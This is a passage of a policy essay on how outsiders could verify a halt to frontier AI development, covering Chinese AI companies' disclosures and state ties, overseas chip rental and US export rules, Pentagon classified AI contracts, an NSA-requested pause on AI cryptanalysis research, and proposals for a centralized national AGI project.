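Software is much easier to copy than a bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, from the spy Klaus Fuchs. It still needed four years to find uranium, build reactors and produce the plutonium, as the physicist Rudolf Peierls recounts in The New York Review of Books. A state that stole the weights of a finished AI model could run them within days on chips it already owned. It would not have to build a reactor that satellites could find, and its first success would not release radioactive dust that other countries could detect.

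A developer would also struggle to prove that it had stopped. South Africa could do this by putting its bomb uranium under inspection, but a developer cannot show that it has deleted the last copy of a model. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents to 24 of the IAEA's tools. The closest match to a nuclear inventory is a list of all the hardware in a data center, which Krawec rates as having low feasibility for now because no international body has the power to demand one. Even a complete list would count only machines and would not show whether copies of a model remain.

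Civilian use is an even better cover for AI than it was for germ weapons. Biopreparat's factories had equipment and safety features that an expert might question, and the Western experts who visited in 1991 became suspicious. Visitors to a data center would find no such clue, because developers use the same chips to train models and to serve customers.

Fordow is therefore the closer precedent for a promise to stop construction, and a rival could hope to find a large new site within about three years. Biopreparat is closer for capabilities research or internal use of models in existing buildings, which an observer would probably need an insider to detect. Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting and paying whistleblowers. The US markets regulator, for example, gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular face-to-face interviews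 with staff, in case a state stops its employees from contacting inspectors.

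## Chinese AI companies between market and state

From outside, China's leading AI developers look partly like listed American companies and partly like a state program. Unlike Biopreparat, they are real businesses, with customers, investors and competitors, and several publish more about their models than American companies do. But the Chinese government can demand their help, control what they send abroad and close the records that foreigners use to study them.

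### What the companies publish

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) have all published the weights of some of their models. The weights reveal a model's size and design, and the papers that accompany them often describe the training. Outsiders can use these details to estimate the size of a training run with a common rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

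DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters, which are the adjustable numbers the model uses at each step. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text and other data. From these figures, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek also reported that the run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. That would mean each chip ran at about a third of its top speed, which is plausible for a large run.

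DeepSeek's cost figures covered only V3's official training and left out earlier research and experiments. The company used 2,048 chips for that run, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation. The paper describes the run in detail but includes very little about the rest of DeepSeek's work.

Z.AI and MiniMax have published regular accounts since they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

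| First half of 2026 | Z.AI | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Rise in research and development from a year earlier | 34% | 139% |

MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in research spending mainly to cloud services for training. The company paid its 568 employees $68.9 million in total. So even if every employee worked in research, at least $228 million of the research spending went on something else, presumably mostly compute. If MiniMax stopped all its training, the drop in research spending should be obvious, but as with Anthropic, a halt to its large runs alone might not show.

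The figures are also published late. Hong Kong requires listed companies to report results only twice a year, within two months of the end of the first half and three months of the end of the year. If MiniMax stopped training on January 1, the first accounts showing this might not be published until the end of August, more than three months later than for a US company.

Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) contains technical details that American developers rarely give investors. Its GLM-5.3-Flash model has 18 billion active parameters and a training set of roughly 30 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of a 10^26-operation run. The company also told investors that it was training its next base model and wanted it to be larger, so rivals knew in late August that a major run was under way.

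Z.AI even described some of its internal deployment. An AI agent running on GLM-5.3 helped engineers build the software that serves GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese chips, and halved the development time for part of it. The company calls this an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which a model helps to improve itself. Z.AI may be exaggerating to impress investors, but outsiders seldom learn this much about internal deployment anywhere.

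Alibaba and Tencent publish quarterly results, but these combine AI with shopping, games and other businesses. Tencent's capital spending fell 24% in the third quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. Its executives blamed the supply of AI chips, so the drop was not a sign of restraint.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, publishes a list of registered generative AI services. At the end of 2024 it had 302 entries, each giving the service's name, provider and registration date. Only services offered to the public in China have to register, so a model that a company or ministry kept for its own researchers would not be on the list.

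### What the companies and the state can withhold

The hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for its early work, so at first the company had no outside investors to inform. It doesn't have to publish accounts, including half-yearly results, as Z.AI and MiniMax do, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. Outsiders know DeepSeek mainly through the models and papers it chooses to release.

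DeepSeek's staff may also be hard to reach. In March 2025, *The Information* reported that High-Flyer was holding some employees' passports, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States. Researchers who can't attend conferences or interview for jobs abroad can't take information to competitors there.

The Chinese government has better access to these companies than the US government does. Company law requires businesses to provide for the activities of Communist Party organizations, and the Party's constitution calls for an organization wherever at least three members work. Local government funds invested in Z.AI before it went public. State-linked investors have taken 1% stakes, often called golden shares, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat. These ties mean Beijing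 would probably know long before Washington if one of the companies had stopped its research, though they don't prove that officials direct that research.

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and to keep secret what they know about it. Chinese officials reply that the law also obliges intelligence agencies to respect people's rights, and that Beijing does not ask companies to break other countries' laws. Foreign lawyers disagree about how far the duty to assist goes. For an observer, the duty of secrecy is the bigger problem. A company would have to deny helping a secret project whether or not it was helping, so its denial is almost no evidence either way.

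Foreign researchers have also lost some of their sources. In 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, suspended many foreign institutions' access to dissertations, conference papers and official statistics. Wind, a financial data provider, restricted foreign access to information about company ownership. Foreign analysts became less likely to notice a change in one of the companies, even though the companies themselves had not become more secretive.

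### What the Chinese military asks for in public

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have published thousands of requests for AI products, even though one would expect a state program to hide its purchases. They did so partly because of military-civil fusion, a policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military modernization. The established defense companies had struggled to develop the technology, and the PLA had to tell unfamiliar suppliers what it wanted in order to get bids from them.

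*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related PLA tenders from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to help commanders choose targets, sensors to find American ships and submarines, and tools to counter American satellites. It also asked for face and gait recognition, and for systems to make and detect fake videos. One tender called for simultaneous control of more than 80 aircraft over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the tenders had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes.

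*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of contracts awarded to 1,560 organizations in the same two years. Of these organizations, 338 won at least two contracts, and close to three-quarters of the 338 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that do not report any state ownership. These vendors won 764 contracts. If each notice had one winner, the 338 organizations won about 1,635 contracts in all, and nontraditional vendors won about 47% of those.

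State-owned companies and defense-linked research institutes still took 11 of the top 15 places. Some of the nontraditional vendors probably also have hidden or informal ties to the state, which McFaul and colleagues could have missed because they had to rely on companies' own accounts of their ownership.

A patient reader of Chinese can easily see some of China's military demand for AI in the tenders, but they are much less useful for finding a frontier AI effort. The 2,090 notices with a stated value totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average. The total would have paid for about five days of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026. The collection contained no classified documents and no tenders for major weapons systems. If the PLA were paying for a secret frontier model, the contract would almost certainly be missing from the collection.

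According to McFaul and colleagues, a company that completes an openly tendered contract may then be invited to bid for work that the PLA does not advertise. The public record of a supplier's military work could therefore end just as that work became important.

The tenders are no longer accessible online. Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents, partly for that reason and partly because the material is sensitive, so other researchers can't easily check their reading. An observer also couldn't tell from the tenders' disappearance whether the military had bought less AI or had stopped advertising its purchases.

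### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies have done much of their training outside China, where it creates records that Beijing doesn't control. US rules long made it easier for them to rent advanced chips abroad than to own them. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary has needed a license to obtain such chips since 2023. But if a Malaysian company bought the chips legally and a Chinese company used them over the internet, American regulators had little basis for punishing either.

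Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* describes the resulting compromise as training abroad and running the finished models at home. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers by late 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026). Huxiu's industry essay *中国AI大迁徙* (2026) gives an estimate that Chinese companies could use about a million H100-equivalents remotely, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia. That total is about 50% higher than the median estimate of the chips smuggled into China.

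The owner of a rented cluster keeps contracts and invoices and may have to inform lenders and shareholders. Sales of the chips also appear in their maker's accounts. According to Caijing, Nvidia's filings showed that the share of its revenue billed to Singapore rose from 15% in late 2023 to about 22%, although more than 99% of the equipment went elsewhere. Over a similar period, the data center capacity under contract in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, grew from less than 400 MW to more than 2.3 GW. Researchers can use these totals to decide where to look for tenants, but not to identify them.

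Governments can find out more. On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said publicly that Moonshot had used a cluster of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand to train its models. Rival governments seldom name the country and the type of chip a particular company used for training. But Kratsios spoke after Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model, so his statement doesn't show that the US government noticed the training run in time to respond.

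Renting can also be hard to trace. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor on Alibaba's behalf. A search for leases in Alibaba's name would have missed this arrangement. Huxiu reports that in March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives in their suitcases to avoid sending their data over the internet. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there.

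### The November 2026 rule

On November 19, 2026, the United States began to control this kind of renting. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Data centers that were already providing such compute have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

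The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. Huxiu equates this to about 750 H100s. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations, so no frontier run of that size could stay below the limit. The same number of chips could repeat the pretraining of GLM-5.3-Flash in about four months. A company can't avoid the limit by splitting its work between connected data centers, because the rule counts them together.

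Licensing creates new records because a supplier has to ask who owns its customer's customers. A separate rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, already requires some applicants for chip export licenses to list remote users with Chinese owners. These lists will go to American officials and mostly won't be made public.

The rule also gives Chinese companies a reason to hide work they used to do fairly openly. A company that still wants foreign chips may now conceal its ownership behind a shell company, a practice that was already illegal, according to Caijing. Others will stop using compute overseas. Moonshot has reportedly given up a $150 million lease on Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and unnamed sources told The Business Times that the usual six months between its major releases could double if it lost all its overseas compute. A longer wait for the next Kimi model would then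 be poor evidence that Moonshot had chosen to slow down.

### Bringing the work home

Some training has always taken place in China. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek trains its models there and used about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for the later training of V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. According to the essay, other companies will probably move to inland computing hubs such as Qingyang, Gui'an, Horinger and Ulanqab. Plans for Ulanqab call for 800 MW, and builders delivered the first 120 MW within a year.

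Satellites can photograph these hubs as easily as they can photograph Johor, and the buildings might even be easier to find because their chips need more power. Replacing a million rented H100-equivalents with chips like those at Horinger would take about 2,600 MW, roughly three times what recent Nvidia chips would draw. China would have to build or free that capacity first.

Outsiders would find it much harder to learn who was using the chips. There would be no foreign landlord to question, no American license application and no Nvidia invoice, and Chinese law could forbid the local operator to talk. One of the hubs could rent half a building to Moonshot and the other half to the military without outsiders knowing. So the rule probably makes China's total compute a little easier to measure and each company's share harder to measure. The rule may still benefit the United States overall if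 it slows Chinese developers enough, but American analysts will lose some of their best evidence about those developers.

### Commercial pressure and state control

One view is that competition will keep these companies visible. MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, and Z.AI earned 86.5% of its revenue by selling access to its models online. Customers will leave if the companies stop releasing new models. Both companies also lose money and may need to raise more, which is difficult for a company that tells investors nothing. If either failed to publish its results, the Hong Kong exchange would normally suspend trading in its shares, which outsiders would notice.

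Money is not much of an obstacle for the state, though. MiniMax's adjusted loss was running at about $590 million a year, roughly 0.25% of China's official defense budget for 2024. Beijing could fund the company's research even if MiniMax had no customers.

On October 16, 2026, Beijing also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reports that the controls could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, a size that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max already exceed. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for national defense. The proposed ban suggests that officials expect such systems to exist, but it doesn't prove that they do.

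Companies had to register certain technology transfers from the day of the proposal, before the public had commented on it. Six days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Officials can evidently get these companies to respond quickly. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in July officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

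Chinese officials describe the controls as ordinary regulation. The commerce ministry says they will prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and that they do not target any country. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, points out that the United States, the European Union and Japan also manage technology exports, and says some countries restrict China's research while forcing it to hand over technology. Zhao Qiuyan, an industry researcher, considers treating "core" and "important" models separately a precise way to stop dangerous technology from spreading. When Kratsios accused Moonshot, a foreign ministry spokesman attributed China's progress to self-reliance and international cooperation, and objected to using trade and technology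 as political weapons.

*Global Times* is state-run and unlikely to quote an expert who thinks the controls are a mistake. But the draft does leave room for openness. It would exempt technology that companies have already made public, simplify licensing for open-source exports, and leave out foreign customers who use a model through a website or app. Foreigners could therefore keep testing what the largest Chinese models can do even if Beijing stopped companies from publishing the weights. They would lose direct evidence of a model's size, though, and a missing release could be due to a late license.

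The two views are easier to reconcile if secrecy doesn't have to cover a whole company. Hiding all of MiniMax would attract attention within weeks. It would be simpler to move 30 researchers and a few thousand chips to a classified project while the company kept selling its models. Its accounts would hardly change, and outsiders would still see most of the evidence that competition produces.

### If one company announced a halt

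If Z.AI announced that it had stopped its large training runs, and its next financial results showed a sharp fall in research spending, that would be fairly good evidence that it had stopped. It would be weak evidence that DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance or Moonshot had done the same, since they compete with Z.AI and might welcome the chance to get ahead.

If several of these companies stopped within the same few weeks, especially while they were earning good money, the most likely explanation would be an order from Beijing. An observer could then have more confidence in each halt, because the government has the means to enforce it. But the government could exempt its own laboratories from the order, so the companies' halt may be no evidence that the military has stopped.

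A real halt at a company could be a sign of new work elsewhere, since it frees researchers and chips that the state might want. For illustration, suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that the state is taking over Z.AI's best people for a secret project. If the state is doing this, there is a 30% chance that Z.AI announces a halt to explain the change. If not, there is a 5% chance that it announces a halt for some other reason. The announcement would then raise the probability of a secret project from 5% to 24%, even though Z.AI told the truth. The secret project would look less likely if the researchers turned up at Moonshot or ByteDance, and more likely if several well-known ones stopped publishing and nobody could say who employed them.

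## When AI companies take on classified work

A state can hide AI work inside a company that stays in public view. It can become a customer and then ask the company to do more, without seizing it or moving its best researchers to a secret laboratory. American developers have been moving toward this arrangement since 2024, while their commercial business has kept growing.

### From supplier to state laboratory

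| Step | What outsiders can no longer see | What they still can |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a released model to a ministry | How the ministry uses it | The model itself, contract notices |
| Running it on classified networks | Which version runs there, how much, and what goes wrong | The public version, announcements |
| Adapting it with classified data | The adapted model and its abilities | The original model, job notices for cleared staff |
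| Training on government sites | Some permits, and who uses the chips | Buildings, power lines, cooling equipment |
| Full state direction | Releases, accounts, most staff who might talk | Buildings, power, specialists who have left public work |

When a ministry buys a released model, any other customer can test the same model. When a model runs on a classified network, even its developer may see little of how it is used, because most of the company's employees can't read the logs. Companies learn about misuse largely from logs, so they may know less about their most sensitive customer's use than about anyone else's.

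Adapting a model with classified data creates a version that outsiders have never tested. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. Anthropic said feedback from those agencies had shaped the models, but did not say whether it had trained them on classified data.

Training a model on classified data can take too little computation to notice. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens of secret reports. That takes 6 × 10^22 operations by the rule of thumb used for DeepSeek, which 1,000 H100s could finish in under two days at 40% efficiency. Public tests of the original model would then set only a lower bound on what the government's version can do.

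When a company trains a model on a government site, outsiders can see the building but not who is using the chips. Under full state direction, officials decide what the company trains, and the work may be hidden inside a special access program. No American developer has publicly entered such an arrangement.

### What the Pentagon has disclosed

In June 2025 the Pentagon published a contract notice for OpenAI with a ceiling of $200 million and committed just under $2 million of that at the start. A month later it announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI.

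The classified agreements of 2026 came with much less detail. xAI reached one in February, and OpenAI published an account of its agreement, including some of the contract language, on February 28. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It covers Impact Level 6 networks, which hold secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official term for more sensitive ones. It gives no prices, start dates or model names.

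The announcement doesn't date the contracts. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still settling the details. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained to the defense secretary in July that the Pentagon had provided "virtually no details" to Congress or the public. She asked for the full contracts and whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, a startup that had not yet publicly released a model, so outsiders had no public version to test.

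Foreign readers have access to the same press release. *Drawing the Line*, a Fudan University commentary published in Shanghai in June 2026, begins with the eight names, the two network levels and the phrase "lawful operational use".

Usage figures also need careful reading. In May the Pentagon reported that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI platform. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official with access to the platform who reported being unable to build agents on it at all.

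### What the Anthropic dispute revealed

The best public information about classified use came from the dispute over Anthropic's limits on using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes". On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts these steps and calls the government's record justifying them "slim".

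The case split in two because the government had used two laws. Anthropic (2026) said in its appeal brief that the California court blocked one designation on March 26. The other went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused to suspend it in April. According to the April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the military began using Claude in 2024. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the appeals court upheld the designation on September 25, with one judge dissenting. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials then asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026) in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon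 fight*.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said the Pentagon had previously relied on a single model. A rival could hardly have learned either fact from contract notices. If Anthropic and the Pentagon had parted amicably, the change might never have become public.

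### AI sites on government land

In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites that might suit AI data centers, and in July it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It wanted the first data centers running by the end of 2027. In October 2025 the Air Force offered private developers about 3,100 acres on five bases, roughly two-thirds of it at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

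Both offers were public because the government needed bidders, much as the Chinese military published tenders to reach unfamiliar suppliers. The developers would pay for the data centers and could serve ordinary customers from them. A cluster at Edwards Air Force Base might therefore be doing civilian work, and an analyst who assumed that every data center on a base was a military project would raise many false alarms.

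The government is also acquiring machines large enough for frontier training. In October 2025 the Energy Department, Nvidia and Oracle announced Solstice, a planned system of 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. If those chips match the B200s described earlier, Solstice would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s and could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

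Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order required the Energy Department to join its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform, propose at least 20 scientific problems for it to address, and demonstrate it on one of them within 270 days, by August 21, 2026. The order set no budget, but the department announced more than $320 million of related spending that December. Also that month, 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed agreements to take part. Ten weeks later Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, so the list of partners soon no longer reliably showed who was doing the work.

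The order applies classification rules to the platform. The Energy Department does open science and designs nuclear weapons, and a foreign government can learn which machines exist and which companies help, but not how their time is divided between the two kinds of work.

A machine can also move between open and classified work. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that the laboratory was moving from open research to its classified network. Venado has 2,560 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. A training run of 10^26 operations would take it about three years, so it is useful for running a frontier model and studying what it can do, but not for training one from scratch.

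### The cryptography pause

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published two new attacks on cryptographic methods. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) covers HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, but the companies' later findings did, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones, became involved.

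*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in private talks since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause. On December 3, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

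In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods or exact timelines, and they did not mention a pause. Two days later, a Reuters report, carried in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two unnamed sources who said all three companies had paused.

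| Event | When it happened | When the press reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with the NSA | From the summer of 2026 | December |
| Anthropic's pause | October, according to one source | December 3 |
| Google's pause | November | December 7 |
| OpenAI's pause | Not disclosed | November 30 |

So Anthropic had stopped a line of research for at least a month before the public heard of it. Flerov's method of noticing that a subject had vanished from the journals would have worked poorly, because Anthropic had recently published papers on lattice cryptography, a neighboring field. A reader counting its cryptography papers might have concluded that nothing had changed. The joint statement treats the lattice papers as unrelated to the weaknesses.

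### What a foreign rival could infer

Even if Chinese intelligence accepts that the companies paused, it can't conclude that American work on these weaknesses has stopped, because the reported request allowed for a small team working with the NSA. That team would be harder to observe than the companies' researchers had been.

The request is also poor evidence of what the NSA wants. An agency would ask for a pause whether it hoped to repair American systems before anyone attacked them or to keep the weaknesses for its own use. If the request is equally likely under either motive, a rival that considered the two motives equally likely beforehand should still do so afterward.

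A rival can learn more from the public warning of December 2, in which the government urged everyone to move to newer encryption. Once users have moved, the weaknesses are much less useful to a code-breaker. Suppose an agency that wanted to repair the weaknesses had a 90% chance of issuing the warning, and one that wanted to exploit them had a 30% chance. A rival who had thought the two aims equally likely would then raise its estimate for repair from 50% to 75%. But the NSA may want to do both, and it could still read messages it had already recorded.

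The official notices didn't make clear what the flaws were. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from December 2. One, from the NSA and two other federal bodies, found no immediate and widespread threat. The other, from the NSA alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Neither named an algorithm, but a rival could still narrow the search. The recommended new standards replace the methods that computers use to agree on keys and sign messages, so the weaknesses are probably in older methods of that kind, such as RSA or elliptic curves.

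VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. His account relies on unnamed sources, but if it is right, government intervention is another possible reason a model has not been released, and the developer may not be free to disclose it.

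The secret lasted a few months, even though three companies shared it. A similar secret might last longer in future. According to Reuters, the NSA is considering getting a first look at important findings, as well as security clearances for AI researchers who do sensitive cryptography. At the leak rates assumed earlier, the yearly chance of a leak from a team of 25 would fall from 12% to about 1% if its members faced prison for talking. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intends formal rules or who would enforce them. Altman said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption, which he called a special case.

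This case also shows that a company's contracts reveal little about its ties to the state. While Anthropic was under a Pentagon ban, it was working closely with a Pentagon agency.

### Does classified work make a halt less believable?

One argument is that each new classified contract makes a company's promise to stop less believable, because rivals can't count the work that secrecy hides and must assume it is going on.

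Secrecy hides some kinds of work much better than others. Outsiders can see almost nothing of the military's use of a model on a secret network, but they will be able to photograph a new data center at Oak Ridge about as easily as one in Texas.

A rival can't measure hidden work exactly, but it can often put an upper limit on it. If a company's only classified machine were Venado, which has 2,560 chips, a rival could be fairly sure that nobody was using it for a secret frontier training run. It couldn't be as sure about capabilities research or internal use of a finished model, for which that many chips may be enough. Classified work therefore reduces a rival's confidence in a promise to stop research more than in a promise to stop large runs, at least until larger machines like Solstice are used for it.

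The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a rival must assume the worst. A rival can instead weigh the possibility that a secret project exists. A government that treated every possible secret project as real could never believe any halt, whether or not AI companies held classified contracts. Soviet officers reasoned roughly this way about American germ weapons and were wrong.

Even so, a small classified branch can make a company's halt much harder to verify, because a developer that meant to cheat would choose the place where it was least likely to be caught. The branch's size hardly matters once it can hold the forbidden work. In the earlier example, a quiet year raised confidence in a company's halt from 50% to 91%, because d was 0.9. Suppose the company also has such a branch, with a d of 0.13, the rough figure for past state programs. If a cheating company would certainly use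 the branch, a quiet year raises confidence only to 53%. If there is an even chance that it would cheat in its ordinary buildings instead, confidence reaches 67%.

One reply is that government sites may be easier to declare and inspect than private ones. Their addresses are public, and a government can order its own laboratory to admit inspectors. The United States has already let IAEA inspectors check surplus bomb material at Oak Ridge and Savannah River, two of the four sites that the Energy Department chose for AI. But those inspectors were checking sealed containers, while an AI inspector would want to see what the computers were doing, which is what classification protects.

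Another reply is that the contracts are tiny beside the companies' commercial business. The four awards of 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million, about what Anthropic spent on compute in a week during the third quarter of 2026. The 2026 agreements have no published price. The size of the 2025 awards is a good reason to doubt that they would pay for a secret training run. It is a weak answer to the other fears, because customers and investors have already paid to train the models, and copying a finished one onto a classified network costs very little.

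Tighter security can also reduce theft. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). If China could steal an American model, it could carry on from the same point during a halt in the United States, so better security makes it easier for Washington to consider a halt.

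It has the opposite effect on Beijing. A spy who can steal a model can also report whether the company is still training new ones. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, claim that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and that China may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does. Much of their evidence comes from unnamed insiders, and VandeHei's account of the NSA suggests that Washington has since caught up. But if Harris and Harris were even partly right, China had a fairly high d for American companies, and expelling its spies would lower that d. China would then need some other reason to believe that an American halt was real.

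### Proposals for a single national project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the government fund a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches people at almost every mental task. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consulting firm Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how such a project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists.

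*America's Superintelligence Project* treats secrecy mainly as protection against theft and sabotage. It calls for a new data center with security built in from the start, because existing ones depend on Chinese parts that could contain hidden access. It also warns that superintelligence would concentrate power in a way that ordinary checks and balances can't handle, and it proposes a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no person or small group could use superintelligence alone. Parts of the report are blacked out, and the lengths of the gaps are randomized.

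In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make a government-led project safer if one happens, but takes no position on whether the government should centralize the work. Under her proposals, Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse new training runs. Staff would report dangerous abilities at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Anyone who disagreed could use a protected channel, with a stand-in to argue their case without naming them. Junior technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

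Nearly all of this oversight would inform only insiders. The reports would go to the board, selected officials, internal auditors and a risk team, all of whom would presumably hold clearances. If the board halted a training run, insiders would know within hours, but a foreign government might never find out. A log of every training decision could still help convince inspectors later, as South Africa's plant records did.

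Centralizing the work would itself leave traces. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to buy so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model, although lawyers dispute how far the law reaches. Several companies would then stop large training runs at about the same time. As with a simultaneous halt in China, a rival might mistake this for restraint while the work continued in one place. Foreign researchers who couldn't get clearances would start looking for other jobs, which might reveal the project.

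A single project would at least give a rival one organization to negotiate with and fewer sites to watch. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that the project develop ways to verify international limits on AI, including controls built into chips, and share that research with other countries. Harris and Harris want the project tied to offensive counterintelligence that disrupts similar projects abroad. If the project had sabotaged a government's laboratories, that government would be unlikely to believe a claim that the project had stopped.

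## What inspection could add for companies and for states

An outsider can photograph a data center, estimate its power and count its owner's chips, but only someone with access can see what the chips are computing. Access is also the only sure way to learn which model a developer's staff use internally, which tenant is using half of a shared building, and whether a "delayed" training run was ever scheduled for the earlier date. Inspection would therefore help most in verifying a halt to large training runs, capabilities research or internal use, which outsiders can't check by satellite.

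A company that admits inspectors risks exposing trade secrets and customers' private data, though it already shares some of both with auditors and suppliers under contract. Inspections of a military may reveal to an enemy how it would fight.

### Counting chips

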